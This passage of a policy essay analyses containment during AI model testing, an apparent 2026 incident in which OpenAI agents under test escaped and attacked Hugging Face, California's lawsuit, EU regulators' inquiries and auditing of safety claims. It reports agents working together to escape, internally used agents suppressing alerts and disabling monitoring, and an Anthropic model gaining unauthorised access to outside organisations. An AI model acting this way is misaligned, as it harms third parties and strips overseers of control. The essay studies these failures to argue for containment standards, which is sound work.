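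The code may make testing more dangerous if a company doesn't contain its tests securely. Good evaluators give a model the tools and time to show its full abilities, and they often remove safeguards to see what it could do in the hands of an attacker. The better they do this, the more secure the containment has to be. Samwald and colleagues tell companies to consider the risks this extra access creates for model security, but don't tell them to consider the risk to third parties.

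### Would compliance have changed the outcome?

The code plausibly would have prevented the escape if OpenAI had applied it generously. An outside evaluator with time to examine the test environment might have found the weakness. But the code requires outsiders to evaluate the model, and it requires outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. OpenAI has many security experts, so it could reasonably have decided that it didn't need an outside review. Prompt reporting might have shortened the attack or warned other companies, but it could not have prevented the escape.

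A short technical standard on containing models during tests would probably have helped more. It could require developers to block outside connections by default, keep agents from communicating with each other unless the test needs it, run a monitor that the agents can't alter, and put a named person in charge of stopping the test. The monitoring requirement matters because OpenAI later disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

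None of these controls requires deciding how many lives a model may put at risk, so the incident supports the case for standardising procedures now. Companies also have good reason to agree on containment, because OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company and any developer could be attacked next.

The sceptics can still point out that no committee had written such a standard by July 2026. A committee drafting one in 2024 might have considered a single agent escaping, but not hundreds working together. The best public account of the agents' behaviour came from two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had to get their information from OpenAI. Knowledge really is concentrated, and a committee would need regular access to such investigations to keep its standard current.

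We can learn much less about thresholds from the incident. Nobody needed a precise measure of acceptable risk to see that agents under test should not attack Hugging Face. A threshold would have mattered more if the test had gone well and shown that the model was very good at hacking, because OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to release it.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state argues that the company's conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law because it endangers critical infrastructure and the public. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from that conduct. Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety.

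*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's complaint says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

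These positions would be easier to judge if a containment standard existed. The state could show which control was missing, or OpenAI could show that it had done what careful developers do. OpenAI's point that its rivals face the same problem would not fully answer the state, because a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat owners without radios were in 1932. The court has not yet decided whether California's account is right.

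### Whether companies comply and whether risk falls

Comparing the texts shows what a company has promised or what a law requires of it, but not whether the company does these things. For example, OpenAI signed the code, but the public record does not show whether OpenAI complied and the code was not enough, OpenAI failed to comply, or the code did not apply to the test.

Regulators also have trouble getting information from AI companies. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. The office questioned Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Uuk says that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. California accuses OpenAI of withholding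 similar information. The open letter to EU leaders points out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Even the meaning of the duties can be unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. An auditor can use such a checklist to see whether a company has appointed a risk officer, but also needs to know whether that officer has ever stopped a project.

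*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors use secure access to non-public information to assess frontier developers against relevant standards and verify their safety claims. Standards bodies could usefully write the criteria for these audits, because two auditors can't reach comparable verdicts if each invents its own.

It is harder to establish whether compliance reduces risk, and counting reports could mislead. Suppose developers have 100 near misses in one year and report 10. The year after a new standard takes effect, they have 60 and report 30. Reports have tripled, although near misses have fallen by 40 per cent. To avoid this mistake, auditors would need to search the companies' own logs for unreported cases and divide the total number of near misses by the hours that agents had run. They could then compare companies that had adopted a containment standard with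 those that had not.
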